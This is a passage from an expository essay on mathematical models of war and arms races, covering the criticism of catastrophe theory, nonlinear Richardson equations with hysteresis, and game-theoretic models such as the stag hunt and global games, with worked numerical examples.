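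Sussmann and Zahler's *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978) is the most relevant critique because it uses the Isnard–Zeeman model as its main example. They argue that the catastrophes in such models only restate that discontinuities exist, that the hypotheses are ambiguous or far-fetched, and that the models use no deep mathematics. They also argue that Thom's theorem is inherently uninformative for applications. In their view, catastrophe theory helps neither qualitatively nor quantitatively, and there are better and simpler tools.

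#### Do the catastrophes only restate the jumps?

Zeeman's method of building models is open to this charge. In his model of an aggressive dog, he deduces the shape of the whole surface from the fact that the dog's behaviour has two modes under some conditions. If the only evidence for a cusp in war were that nations either fight or give way, the cusp would add little to that observation.

The war model, however, starts from a split in public opinion, which a survey could detect before any jump in policy. Sudden policy changes, hysteresis and divergence then follow from an assumption about how the government responds. If that assumption were true, the model would explain these features, so the charge is too strong as a criticism of how the model is built. It is fairer as a criticism of the evidence, because in his passage on war Zeeman cites no survey or particular conflict, and he supports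 the model mainly by noting that the resulting pattern looks familiar.

#### Are the hypotheses ambiguous or far-fetched?

This criticism is the most serious. The model is unclear about what "cost" means, as well as about which peak the government climbs. If cost means losses already suffered, a nation at peace has none, and the path from concession to war makes little sense. If it means the expected cost of fighting, the path makes sense, but the nation's response to losses during a war then depends on how those losses change its expectations.

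Placing every action on a single line also causes problems. Zeeman puts negotiation and compromise in the inaccessible middle, between surrender and attack, yet governments often negotiate while they fight. His doves want to surrender, but many people who oppose a war want a negotiated settlement. If their support peaks there, negotiation is one of the two stable policies. Later modellers of war turned to the butterfly catastrophe, which has two more control factors to identify than the cusp.

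Threat and cost also have no units, so the model gives no date or level at which to expect a war and cannot be wrong about when one will start. Zeeman did assign measurements in a study of riots at Gartree Prison in 1972, measuring "alienation" by punishment plus segregation, and "tension" by sickness plus governor's applications plus welfare visits. Critics objected that these variables were arbitrary and that the statistical methods were improper. Rosser, who defends catastrophe theory in general, finds most of this criticism valid. A cusp model therefore needs both numbers and a reason to think that they measure the control factors.

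#### Does Thom's theorem do any work?

Ordinary calculus is enough to find the point at which the doves' peak disappears in the invented population, because the slope and curvature of the support curve must both be zero there. A modeller who can write down how support depends on policy can find the jumps the same way, without Thom's theorem.

The theorem is more useful when no formula is available, but it leaves too many questions about a war unanswered. For example, it does not determine a nation's path to surrender. Whether the nation escalates or scales back as its costs rise depends on how threat and cost relate to a and b, which the theorem does not specify.

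So Sussmann and Zahler are largely right about the war model, although "inherently uninformative" goes too far for applications in general. Poston points out in his encyclopedia article that physicists, engineers and, increasingly, biologists have successfully used the methods behind the classification. They apply these methods to nonlinear models with precise data, usually together with other techniques for studying how equilibria appear and disappear. According to Rosser, even the critics accepted that the theory could work in fields such as structural mechanics, where the equations come from known physical laws.

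The previous section's objections about potentials and time hardly affect the war model. Its potential is support with the sign reversed, and Isnard and Zeeman do not treat time as a control factor here.

#### Can data support a cusp?

Sussmann and Zahler also argued that one can fit any surface to a set of points, so an estimate made in one region can never verify the shape of the whole. Rosser replies that this would seem to rule out confidence testing for every nonlinear statistical model. He is right that the problem is not unique to catastrophe theory, but it is still a reason for caution about the war model. Major wars are rare, most observations of most countries come from peacetime, and peacetime data alone are little help in estimating the level of threat at which a war would end. Statisticians have since developed methods for fitting cusps, and political scientists, including Rummel,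 have tested catastrophe models of conflict against data.

The critics' weakest argument concerned Zeeman's model of the stock market. The model contains "chartists", who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and "fundamentalists", who trade on what they believe a share is worth. Zahler and Sussmann called it unscientific because the chartists did not have rational expectations, a charge Rosser describes as ridiculous in retrospect. Models that mix different kinds of trader became much more respectable after the American market fell by 22% on 19 October 1987, and are now commonplace.

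Rosser's defence of the stock market model is good, but it does not apply to the war model. The stock market model regained credibility because economists came to accept its account of how traders behave. The war model makes a different behavioural claim, that governments move to the nearest peak of support, which Rosser's defence does not address.

### What remained after the controversy

Several replies to the critics appeared in *Behavioral Science*. Rosser credits Oliva and Capdevielle's 1980 reply with the complaint that the critics had thrown the baby out with the bathwater. He accepts that enthusiasts exaggerated how widely the theory applied and that some applications were improper, but thinks that economists then overreacted by abandoning it almost entirely.

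Thom, however, largely agreed with the critics about the models' practical use. According to Rosser, he wrote in 1983 that the main criticism, of the models' "pragmatic inadequacy", was "in essence well founded". He still defended the theory as a way of understanding reality and classifying similar situations. *Catastrophe theory and its critics* (Boutot 1993) also grants that the practical results are limited, and asks readers to judge the theory on its philosophical implications as well, as a science concerned more with understanding reality than with acting on it. Even if this defence has philosophical merit, it is little help to a government that wants to know whether one more threat will start a war.

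The criticism that better tools exist has held up well, but models built with those tools still have jumps and multiple equilibria. Rosser describes the spread of economic models with several equilibria, many of which do not meet the strict requirements of catastrophe theory but still jump as conditions change. One of them, a model of lake pollution, relies on a cusp condition described in Thom's book, although the model's author never mentions catastrophe theory by name. Some ecologists still use the name. *Cusps and butterflies* (Petraitis and Dudgeon, 2015) uses catastrophe theory to show marine ecologists that a single model can have one, two or three stable points, so smooth shifts and sudden jumps need not be rival explanations. The decline of catastrophe theory is therefore not evidence against the idea that conflicts can have two stable states.

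A serious gap in the Isnard–Zeeman model is that it leaves out the rival nation. The model treats threat as an external control factor that does not change when the nation prepares for war. In practice, such preparations are likely to alarm the other side, whose response increases the threat. Richardson's equations include this reaction, but not a second stable level of arms.

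## Arms race equations with two stable levels of armament

Richardson's equations can gain a second stable level of arms if a curve replaces the straight-line reaction to the rival:

dx/dt = g − x + k y²/(1 + y²)

dy/dt = g − y + k x²/(1 + x²)

Here x and y are the arms levels of two identical nations, g is the grievance each feels, and k is how strongly each reacts to the other's arms. The terms −x and −y represent Richardson's fatigue and expense, with the unit of time chosen so that their coefficient is one. The equations are an invented example in arbitrary units.

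The curve y²/(1 + y²) is almost flat near zero, steepest at about y = 0.58, and then levels off towards 1, so the reaction never exceeds k. With k = 2, a rise in the rival's arms from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the reaction by 0.06, a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 increases it by 0.13, and a rise from 2.0 to 2.1 increases it by only 0.03. This shape is plausible. A government may assume that a small foreign arsenal is for guarding borders and largely ignore it. Once the arsenal is big enough to support an attack, every addition matters. Near the top of the curve, the government runs out of money, labour or factories.

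A negative g represents goodwill. As in Richardson's 1938 letter, a negative x or y means co-operation outweighs threat. The example assumes that neither side arms against a friend, so the reaction is zero when the rival's level is negative.

### Why identical rivals end up level

Both rates of change are zero at an equilibrium, so x = g + k f(y) and y = g + k f(x), where f is the curve. If x were larger than y, f(x) would be at least as large as f(y), because the curve never falls as arms rise. The two equations would then make y at least as large as x, a contradiction. The same argument rules out y being larger than x, so x = y at every equilibrium.

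The two nations also become level if they start apart. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d(x − y)/dt = −(x − y) − k[f(x) − f(y)]

Both terms on the right reduce the gap, so it shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t). After a while the pair behaves like a single nation, and one graph shows all the equilibria:

g = x − k x²/(1 + x²)

Near any equilibrium the curve is almost straight, so Richardson's stability test applies there. The equilibrium is stable if one more unit of arms on one side leads the other to add less than one unit. For positive x, the slope of the reaction is 2kx/(1 + x²)². Its maximum is about 0.65k, at x = 1/√3, so it can exceed one only if k is above 8/(3√3), or about 1.54. Below that value, each level of grievance has one equilibrium. Above it, the graph of g against x bends back as in the cusp, and two stable levels of arms exist over some range of g.

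### The jump up and the return

Suppose k = 2 and the nations start with no arms and no grievance (g = 0). As g rises to 0.10, arms rise to 0.14 each, and as g reaches 0.135 they rise to 0.30. Any further increase in g makes them jump to 1.54. If g then falls back to 0.10, arms fall only to 1.46, and when g returns to zero they are still at 1. They drop to zero only when g falls below zero.

| Strength of reaction, k | Race starts when g exceeds | Arms jump | Race ends when g falls below | Arms drop |
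|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.154 | 0.35 to 1.25 | 0.094 | 0.89 to 0.12 |
| 2.0 | 0.135 | 0.30 to 1.54 | 0 | 1.00 to 0 |
| 2.2 | 0.121 | 0.26 to 1.80 | −0.105 | 1.09 to −0.10 |
| 3.0 | 0.086 | 0.18 to 2.73 | −0.587 | 1.36 to −0.59 |

A stronger reaction slightly lowers the grievance needed to start an arms race, but makes the race much harder to end. At k = 1.8, removing about two-fifths of the grievance ends the race. At k = 2.2, removing all of it still leaves each nation with 1.56 units of arms, held only because the other has them. The nations then need goodwill towards each other of about 0.10 to bring arms down. At k = 3, they need almost six times as much.

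If only one nation changes its attitude, the change must be larger. With k = 2.2 and the other nation neutral, the race ends only if the first nation's g falls below about −0.21, roughly twice the goodwill each would need if both changed.

### Ways to end a race without goodwill

Goodwill is needed to end the race only if g alone changes, and changes slowly. With no grievance on either side, the race also ends if k falls below 2, for example because each government becomes less alarmed by the other's weapons.

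A large enough joint cut can also move both nations from the high level of armament to the low one. With k = 2.2 and g = 0, the unstable equilibrium is at 0.64. If both nations cut their arms from 1.56 to below 0.64, the remaining weapons provoke too little reaction to sustain the race, and arms continue to fall. In Richardson's linear model, mutual disarmament cannot last while both sides have grievances, but in this model it can largely last. With k = 2 and g = 0.10, two nations that scrap all their arms rearm only to 0.14 each, instead of returning to 1.46.

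Unilateral disarmament fails, as it does in Richardson's model. With k = 2.2 and g = 0, if one nation scraps all its arms while the other keeps 1.56, the armed nation starts to reduce its arsenal, but the disarmed one rearms faster. By the time they are nearly level, both are above 0.64 and the arms race resumes.

### Grievance as normal factor, reaction as splitting factor

In cusp terms, g is approximately the normal factor and k the splitting factor, but the match is not exact because a higher k also pushes arms up. If grievance g stays at 0.13, a pair in restraint at k = 2 starts to race when k rises to 2.2. The point of the cusp is at k = 1.54 and g = 0.19. Near that point, g has to fall by about a quarter of any rise in k to keep the balance between restraint and racing unchanged, so the pure splitting factor is a rise in k combined with a smaller fall in g. Thom's theorem allows such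 combinations.

### Published conflict equations with two stable states

A team of psychologists and mathematicians, Liebovitch, Naudot and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamics of Two-Actor Cooperation-Competition Conflict Models*, study equations of the same family:

dx/dt = m₁x + b₁ + c₁ tanh(y)

dy/dt = m₂y + b₂ + c₂ tanh(x)

Here x and y are the emotional states of two people, groups or nations. The coefficients m₁ and m₂ are negative and pull each actor back towards its own resting state, while b₁ and b₂ determine that state. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is roughly proportional to its argument near zero and levels off at 1 and −1, which limits each actor's influence on the other.

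The behaviour depends on the signs of c₁ and c₂. If both are positive, which the paper calls cooperation, one actor's good mood improves the other's mood, and a bad mood worsens it. When b₁ and b₂ are zero and the actors are alike, they return to neutral if c is smaller than the size of m. If c is larger, neutrality becomes unstable and they end up both positive or both negative. If both coefficients are negative, which the paper calls competition, strong feedback normally leaves one actor positive and the other negative. If the signs differ, the actors' moods oscillate and settle back to neutral. The paper proves that two actors never settle into a permanent cycle when b₁ and b₂ are zero.

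In an arms race each side's weapons increase the other's, so the relevant case is the one with two positive coefficients, which is confusingly called "cooperation". In the "competition" case, the two stable states are victory for one side or the other, rather than restraint and racing.

The model can therefore have two stable states, but Liebovitch and colleagues mostly keep b₁ and b₂ at zero and vary the strength of the feedback, which splits a neutral state into two without producing a jump out and back. The jumps appear if b₁ and b₂ change together, with a shared value b. With their values of m = −0.9 and c = 3, the stable states at b = 0 are about −3.3 and 3.3, and the equations give folds at b = 1.42 and b = −1.42. Because tanh is symmetrical about zero, whenever two stable states exist, they both exist at b = 0, so removing the push that caused a jump is never enough to undo it. In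 the arms example, by contrast, removing the grievance does end the race if k is between 1.54 and 2.

The paper predicts that one actor alone can reverse the outcome by temporarily changing the sign of its response. In a simulation of the competitive case, both actors return to their old positions if the losing actor does this for 0.75 units of time, but winner and loser change places if it does so for 1.5 units. To end an arms race this way, a government would have to reduce its own weapons in response to its rival's, and stop at the right moment. It would need to know the coefficients to find that moment, and it would be vulnerable in the meantime.

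Liebovitch and colleagues do not fit the model to data. They argue that it matches what conflict researchers have observed, for example that actors with linked interests "sink or swim together", and they suggest laboratory experiments to test the newer predictions. This agreement is only limited support for the model, because they chose the signs of the feedback to represent cooperation and competition.

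Aquino, Guo and Wilson (2019), in *Nonlinear Dynamic Models of Conflict via Multiplexed Interaction Networks*, apply bistability to actual conflicts. They model 7,323 cities, each with its own state x, but a high x means peace and a negative x means war. The equation for a single city, before its neighbours have any effect, is

dx/dτ = (1 − x/a)(1 + x/c)(x − b) + εH

H stands for outside economic conditions, which the paper leaves out by setting ε to zero. It also sets a = c = 1 and b = 0 for every city, which reduces the right-hand side to x − x³. This is the cusp equation with a splitting factor of 1 and a normal factor of zero, so an isolated city has stable states at −1 and 1. Other cities can push it from one state to the other. The size of the push depends on distance, on whether the countries are allies or enemies, and on how much their religious make-up differs. From the formula for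 the folds, a constant push would have to exceed about 0.385 to move a city from peace to war, and an opposite push would have to exceed the same size to move it back.

For 2002–2016, Aquino and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.92 for predicting changes between war and peace. An F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of predicted changes that happened with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. These high scores do not show that cities have two stable states, because the double valley is built into the model for every city. A better test would be to give the same network a single valley and see whether its predictions get worse. The threshold for war also helps the scores. A city counts as being at war if more than 40 violent events a year occur within 500 kilometres, and the team chose that threshold because it maximised F1, although it also equals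 the average number of events.

### Curved equations without a second level

A model can be nonlinear without having two stable levels. Richardson tried adding "submissiveness", which weakens a nation's reaction as its rival pulls ahead. The added terms vanish when the two arsenals are equal, so two identical nations still have only one equilibrium with equal arms, as in the linear model. In any other equilibrium, one nation would be stronger than the other, which is dominance rather than a mutual race.

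Wallace and Wilson (1978), in *Non-linear Arms Race Models*, added nonlinear and discontinuous functions to Richardson's approach and included more than two powers. They report good fits for great-power competition in 1870–1914 and 1954–1974. The fits were best when they assumed that domestic pressure for arms spending and the powers' strategic ambitions both grew over time, and that shifting alignments affected spending. They do not claim a second stable level in their abstract, and the results do not require one, because pressure and ambitions that grow every year will raise spending even if there is only one equilibrium. A discontinuous function can make spending jump, but for the jump to outlast its cause, the discontinuity would have to be in each nation's reaction to the other, so that one side's increase sustains the other's.

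Wallace and Wilson conclude that the arms race of their day would be extremely difficult to control unless the great powers changed their established behaviour. This difficulty is consistent with hysteresis, but steadily growing pressure to arm would also make a race hard to control.

Delays add another kind of instability. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, assume that nations respond to past rather than present arms levels, and that hostility has an upper limit. If hostility is constant and ab exceeds kl, there is still only one equilibrium, but it is stable only if the delay is short enough. For two identical nations with k = l = 1 and a = b = 2, their formula gives a limit of π/6, or about half a year if the coefficients are per year. With a longer delay, the two nations' arms levels swing in opposite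 directions around the equilibrium, and the swings grow. If the responses are curved, the shape of the curves determines whether the swings settle into a regular cycle or keep growing. So an arms race that had been calm for years could quickly become unstable once governments became slower to respond, even without a second level of arms to jump to.

### How much depends on the response curve

For identical nations, any smooth, bounded response that never decreases produces two stable states over some range of g, provided that at some level of armament one more unit of arms on one side provokes more than one on the other. This result requires each nation to respond to its rival's total arms. If each responds only to the gap between the arsenals, the proof that x = y still holds, so the gap is zero at every equilibrium. Each nation's response is then the same at every equilibrium, which allows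 only one level of arms.

The weak start matters as well as the ceiling. Suppose the reaction is ky/(1 + y), which levels off in the same way but is steepest at zero. Setting x = y gives

x² + (1 − g − k)x − g = 0

The product of the two solutions is −g. If there is any grievance, one solution is positive and the other negative, so only one level of arms is possible. A limit on resources is therefore not enough to create both a restrained level and a racing level when both nations have grievances. Two stable states can still exist if there is goodwill. With k = 2 and g = −0.1, the nations can settle either at −0.1, which is mild co-operation, or at 0.77. Both states are possible because a nation does not react to a friend, and this takes the place of a weak initial reaction.

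The positions of the folds are much more sensitive to the curve's shape. The curve y⁴/(1 + y⁴) has the same ceiling as the original and also reaches half of it at y = 1, but rises more steeply in between. With this curve, two stable levels become possible at k = 0.94 instead of 1.54. At k = 2, the race starts at a grievance of 0.38 instead of 0.135, and ending it requires goodwill of 0.19 instead of almost none. The numbers in the table above therefore cannot be used to estimate how much grievance would start a real race.

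Data from quiet years would reveal little about the shape of the curve. With k = 2 and g = 0.10, two restrained nations have 0.14 units of arms each, and a small increase by either would provoke an increase about 0.53 times as large by the other. An analyst who fitted Richardson's linear model to small changes around this point would find a stable equilibrium and predict that raising g to 0.15 would raise arms to about 0.24, but arms would jump to 1.58. The prediction fails because the curve steepens and then levels off at arms levels that the nations have not yet reached.

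The political scientist Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, explains that most arms races are too short to support complicated models. With six observations and four explanatory variables, a model must explain more than 99% of the variation before the result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He also notes that researchers tend to assume a nonlinear form, and recommends testing first whether a straight line would do. That is good advice, but a straight line would probably fit the data from two nations that had stayed in restraint, even if the true relationship were nonlinear, so the test is informative only if the data cover a wide range of arms levels.

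Rattinger describes a similar trade-off in models of cost. He says reviewers agreed that a 1967 model by Caspary gave the most elaborate account of how economic burdens restrain an arms race, but that later statistical studies used cruder versions, largely because Caspary's nonlinear model was hard to estimate. The resource limit at the top of the response curve is therefore hard to measure, even though it is easy to justify.

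### What changes when the rivals are unequal

Real rivals differ in wealth, fear and willingness to bear costs. Jacobo-Villegas, Nava-Sedeño and Obregón-Quintana (2025), in *Asymmetric Outcomes in Two-Actor Conflict Dynamics*, extend the equations of Liebovitch and colleagues to such cases:

dx₁/dt = −m₁x₁ + c₁ tanh(p₁x₂)

dx₂/dt = −m₂x₂ + c₂ tanh(p₂x₁)

The new coefficients p₁ and p₂ control how steeply each actor responds. When c₁ and c₂ have the same sign, the paper proves that the model has two stable states if c₁c₂p₁p₂ > m₁m₂, and otherwise only the neutral one. Near zero, the slopes of the two responses are c₁p₁ and c₂p₂, so this is Richardson's condition for instability, kl > ab, applied at the neutral point. When it holds, the actors move away from neutral until the ceiling on each response stops them at one of the two stable states.

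Because the condition depends on a product, a very reactive actor can make up for a calm one. If both coefficients are positive, the actors settle on the same side of neutral but generally at different distances from it. Jacobo-Villegas and colleagues compare this to two people who support the same political position, one moderately and the other fervently.

They also report, surprisingly, that if the actors differ only in steepness, the one with the less steep response ends up further from neutral. This seems to come from the units, because they simplify the equations by multiplying x₁ by p₂ and x₂ by p₁, which stretches the two scales by different amounts. In one of their examples, m₁ = m₂ = 1, c₁ = c₂ = 1.5, p₁ = 8/9 and p₂ = 2. Solving the original equations gives x₁ = 1.30 and x₂ = 1.48, so the actor with the steeper response is further out, as one would expect. The order reverses only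 after rescaling, when the values become 2.60 and 1.32. Their interpretation of the result as false support among people who appear to cooperate therefore has little basis in the model.

The arms example behaves similarly when the nations differ. Suppose one has k = 3, the other has k = 1.5, and both feel the same grievance. This pair can have two stable levels, although two nations with k = 1.5 could not. As g rises to about 0.125, arms reach 0.30 for the more reactive nation and 0.25 for the calmer one, then jump to 2.05 and 1.34. To end the race, both need goodwill of more than about 0.04. A calm nation can therefore become stuck in a race because its rival is easily alarmed. The difference in how strongly the two nations react has little effect on their arms during restraint but a large effect during the race.

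Two stable levels of armament require both nations to react to each other. If one does not react, its arms depend only on its own grievance, and the other settles at a single level in response. The equations fix both governments' responses in advance and leave out whether either would do better by choosing differently.

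## When restraint and racing are both rational

In game theory, governments choose instead of reacting by a fixed rule, and a pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither government would do better by changing only its own. Suppose two identical nations each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to build a new weapon. In this invented example the weapon costs 6. A nation that has it when its rival does not gains 2, and a nation that lacks it when its rival has it loses 10. Each nation's payoffs are:

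| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −10 |
| Race | −4 | −6 |

Each government does best by matching its rival's choice, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, although both governments prefer mutual restraint. The choices are strategic complements because racing becomes more attractive to one government when the other races.

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis used Rousseau's stag hunt to describe this situation. Hunters who cooperate will catch a stag and all eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers stag but will stay at his post only if he expects the others to stay at theirs.

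### How much trust restraint requires

Let q be the probability that the rival restrains, as the government sees it. On average, restraint pays −10(1 − q) and racing pays −6 + 2q, so restraint is better when q is above 0.5. If the weapon costs c, the gain from having it alone is μ and the loss from lacking it alone is d, the threshold is

q* = (d − c)/(d − μ)

A small change in payoffs can raise this threshold above a government's confidence that the other will show restraint. If the cost falls from 6 to 5, q* rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so two governments that are each 60% confident in the other will switch from restraint to racing. Raising μ from 2 to 4 instead raises q* slightly more, to 0.67.

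With μ = 2 and d = 10, both equilibria exist whenever the cost is between 2 and 10. If each government expects the other to repeat its last choice, restraint lasts until the cost falls below 2, and the race that follows lasts until the cost rises above 10. This is hysteresis under the delay rule, but it arises from what the nations expect of each other rather than from a local minimum of a potential.

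In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a nation does better by racing even if it fully trusts its rival to show restraint. If μ rises to 7 while the cost stays at 6, racing alone yields 1, compared with 0 from mutual restraint. Racing is also the better choice if the rival races, so the only equilibrium is for both nations to race and get −6. Jervis notes that this conclusion no longer holds if they play indefinitely, and that one can then analyse the prisoner's dilemma much like the stag hunt. In long rivalries, the two games therefore differ less than their single-round payoffs suggest.

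Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, which d measures here, drives the problem most strongly. In the first example, reducing d from 10 to 7 lowers q* from 0.5 to 0.2. He contrasts Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear. Austria had strong neighbours and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long, so it had to respond to every disturbance.

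A government can also miss the better equilibrium by never considering it. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compares Britain building alone, Russia building alone and both building, and recommends that Britain build. It does not mention the possibility of neither building.

### How a small fear becomes a race

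Rational leaders have little obvious reason to race if both governments know they are in a stag hunt. Jervis suggested that such spirals happen partly because the actors do not understand them. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that governments that understand the situation perfectly can still race if neither knows what arming would cost the other. This cost includes political and moral considerations, minus benefits such as prestige, so it may be hard for an outsider to judge. In the model, each government knows its own cost, and the two costs are statistically independent.

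Suppose μ = 0.4, d = 10, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. Governments with costs below 0.4 will arm whatever the rival does, but they make up only 5% of the possibilities. A government with a cost of 0.6 would restrain if it were sure of its rival. Given a 5% chance of facing an armed rival, however, restraint pays −0.5 on average and arming pays −0.22, so it arms. Its rival can work this out, and must now allow for a larger chance of facing weapons. In general, if a share p of possible rivals will arm, every government with a cost below μ + p(d − μ) arms too:

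| Step | Governments that arm | Share of all possible governments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cost below 0.40 (bound to arm) | 5% |
| 1 | below 0.88 | 11% |
| 2 | below 1.46 | 18% |
| 3 | below 2.15 | 27% |
| 4 | below 2.98 | 37% |
| 5 | below 3.97 | 50% |
| 6 | below 5.17 | 65% |
| 7 | below 6.60 | 82% |
| 8 | all | 100% |

Both governments can complete these steps of reasoning before either builds anything. In 90% of pairs, neither government is bound to arm and both would prefer mutual restraint, yet both always arm.

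Baliga and Sjöström prove that a race is the only equilibrium if some governments are bound to arm, however small their share, and F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c, where F(c) is the probability that a government's cost is below c. They call this inequality the multiplier condition. It means that a government will arm if it expects every government with a lower cost to arm.

### One equilibrium or two

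A model with only one equilibrium cannot have hysteresis. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for the share of governments that arm when costs are evenly spread and some governments find arming so costly that they would never arm. With μ and d as before and a highest possible cost of 12, the contagion stops when 17% of governments arm. The share rises to 29% if the highest cost is 11, 44% if it is 10.5, and 100% if it is 10. The rise is steep, but each value has only one equilibrium, so raising the highest cost again reverses it exactly.

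Two equilibria appear if low costs are rare. Suppose the highest cost is again 8, but the probability that a government's cost is below c is (c/8)². The multiplier condition then fails. With μ = 0.4, only 0.3% of governments arm in one equilibrium, and all of them arm in the other. If μ rises slowly, the share that arms in the first equilibrium grows to 25% at μ = 2. Above μ = 2 this equilibrium no longer exists, and the share jumps to 100%.

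Lowering μ again, even to zero, may not end the race. A government that is certain its rival will arm stands to lose 10 if it stays unarmed, and arming never costs more than 8. The race is certain to end only if d falls below 8. So mutual fear alone explains why peaceful states race, but whether the race outlasts its cause depends on how the costs are distributed. Baliga and Sjöström also show that the multiplier condition fails when governments know each other's costs almost exactly. In that case, both original equilibria of the stag hunt survive.

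### What talking can achieve

Communication cannot help in a single play of the prisoner's dilemma, because each side will race whatever it hears. It might help in a stag hunt, but even a government that plans to arm wants its rival to stay unarmed. Every government therefore has a reason to claim to be peaceful, so the claim carries no information.

Baliga and Sjöström find a way around this that relies on three groups of governments. Those with the lowest costs of arming are "very tough", those with slightly higher costs are "fairly tough", and the rest are "normal". Before deciding whether to arm, each government sends a message, either Hawk or Dove. The very tough and the normal both say Dove, while the fairly tough say Hawk. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each then knows the other isn't bound to arm. If the messages differ, both arm. If both say Dove, normal governments don't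 arm but very tough ones do.

Fairly tough governments have a reason to admit to being hawkish, because they care most about matching the rival's action, and saying Hawk removes any doubt about what the rival will do. Their admission also helps normal governments. If both governments say Dove, neither is fairly tough. This breaks the chain of fear, and a normal government can show restraint if very tough governments are rare enough.

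They prove that a race is certain without communication, but that communication can bring its probability close to zero if governments that are bound to arm are rare enough. In the example with evenly spread costs, where 5% are bound to arm, solving their equations gives 19% of governments as very tough, 17% as fairly tough and 64% as normal. With communication, both sides restrain in 44% of pairs, compared with none without it. Both arm in 32%, and in the remaining 24% a very tough government arms against a normal one that trusts it. The requirement of rarity is strong, since for both sides to restrain in 99% of pairs, only about four governments in a million could be bound to arm.

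Any equilibrium of this kind that sometimes avoids a race must let governments that are bound to arm deceive and exploit peaceful ones, because governments bound to arm would never reveal themselves. Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the strategies with British naval diplomacy. In 1912 Churchill proposed a "naval holiday", Germany took a hawkish stance, and a race followed. In 1935 Germany agreed to limit its fleet to 35% of Britain's, under a treaty that Hitler did not intend to respect. The two economists chose these cases to fit the theory, so the cases do not test it.

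### When toughness provokes and when it deters

People outside government can use messages to start a race. *The Hobbesian Trap* adds an extremist in one country who is known to want conflict and knows how its government leans. The extremist makes a hawkish statement only when that government is wavering and the reaction abroad will tip it into aggression. The statement makes the rival more likely to act aggressively, and the government, expecting this, becomes more likely to do the same. Even the extremist's silence causes alarm, because it may mean that the government is already hawkish enough to need no provocation. Neither country can safely ignore the extremist on its own, since each expects the other to respond. Baliga and Sjöström give Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000 as an example.

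This works because the choices are strategic complements. They are strategic substitutes if a rival's racing makes racing less attractive, as in the game of chicken. Suppose the weapon costs 6, but the gain from having it alone is 8 and the loss from lacking it alone is 4. Each side now wants to do the opposite of the other, so a government that visibly commits itself to racing deters its rival from racing. The game has two equilibria in which neither side randomises, and in each of them one nation races while the other holds back. This is much like the victory of one side in the "competition" case of Liebovitch and colleagues. Such a model cannot explain a jump from mutual restraint to a mutual race.

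In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) ask which of the two games governments are likely to face. In their model, two sides can challenge each other's share of a territory, and a side that faces a lone challenger may concede. Hawkish moves are complements if conflict would do little harm and moving first gives a large advantage, provided that each extra piece of land is worth less than the last. Otherwise they are substitutes. When conflict would be very harmful, a challenger can expect the other side to back down. Baliga and Sjöström think this is why Khrushchev supported the Cuban revolution in 1960 despite the risk of a major war.

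That result assumes that a side which makes no challenge can always avoid conflict by conceding. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that if the two sides instead feared a surprise attack, a high cost of conflict could make their choices complements. Nuclear weapons therefore do not determine which game two rivals are playing.

A government may not know whether its rival is greedy or fearful. Weapons deter a greedy rival, who wants an easy conquest, but may provoke a fearful one, who wants to destroy them before anyone can use them. In another model from *The Hobbesian Trap*, a small country that is unsure which kind of stronger power it faces may do best to hide whether it is armed. If the stronger power has the right amount of doubt about the weapons, it won't attack, whether it is greedy or fearful, and compulsory inspections would make an attack more likely. The paper compares this policy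 to Saddam Hussein's secrecy in the 1990s.

### Why a sharp switch may be reversible

The strongest theoretical challenge to hysteresis comes from global games, in which each player observes the same conditions with a slightly different small error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that when two players have two choices each, such errors can leave only one reasonable choice for each player as the errors shrink towards zero.

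In the stag hunt with μ = 2 and d = 10, suppose the weapon costs both nations the same, but each has only a private estimate of that cost. Racing is best whatever the rival does if the cost is below 2, and restraint is best if it is above 10. A government whose estimate is exactly 2 thinks there is about an even chance that its rival's estimate is lower, in which case the rival will race. Racing brings a benefit of 10 against a rival that races and 2 against one that doesn't, so the expected benefit is at least about 6, far more than the estimated cost of 2. Governments with estimates slightly above 2 therefore race too, which gives those with slightly higher estimates a reason to race.

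The same reasoning also works downward from high estimates. At an estimate of 10, there is an even chance that the rival's estimate is higher, in which case it will restrain. Racing is then worth at most 6, so the government restrains, and so do governments with slightly lower estimates. The two chains of reasoning meet at 6, so governments with estimates below 6 race and those with estimates above 6 restrain.

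If the true cost falls slowly from 12, both nations therefore switch from restraint to racing at about 6, and they switch back at about 6 if it rises again. When both knew the cost exactly, they could stay in restraint until it fell to 2 and keep racing until it reached 10. Small private errors leave the switch just as sharp but remove the hysteresis, much as the Maxwell rule does. The nations choose the "risk-dominant" equilibrium, which in a symmetric game is the one where each makes the choice that is better if its rival is equally likely to do either. In the stag hunt, racing is risk-dominant when q* is above 0.5.

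A sudden switch by both sides is therefore not evidence of hysteresis. Harrison, in *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, describes the experimental evidence for using global games to select an equilibrium as strong. Unlike governments, however, subjects in an experiment can read the rules of the game they are playing.

The result requires that the choices be strategic complements and that payoffs move steadily in one direction as conditions change. For each choice, there must also be extreme conditions that make it best whatever others do, and the players must consider those extremes possible, because the two chains of reasoning start from them. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner extended the result to any number of players and actions, but found that the equilibrium selected may then depend on fine details of the errors.

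### How history can matter again

For there to be only one equilibrium, the players' private information must also be precise enough relative to public information. In the lecture notes *Global Games* by Muhamet Yildiz of MIT, players have private estimates of conditions and share a public forecast. When the public forecast is precise, each player can predict what the other believes, so they can again coordinate on either equilibrium.

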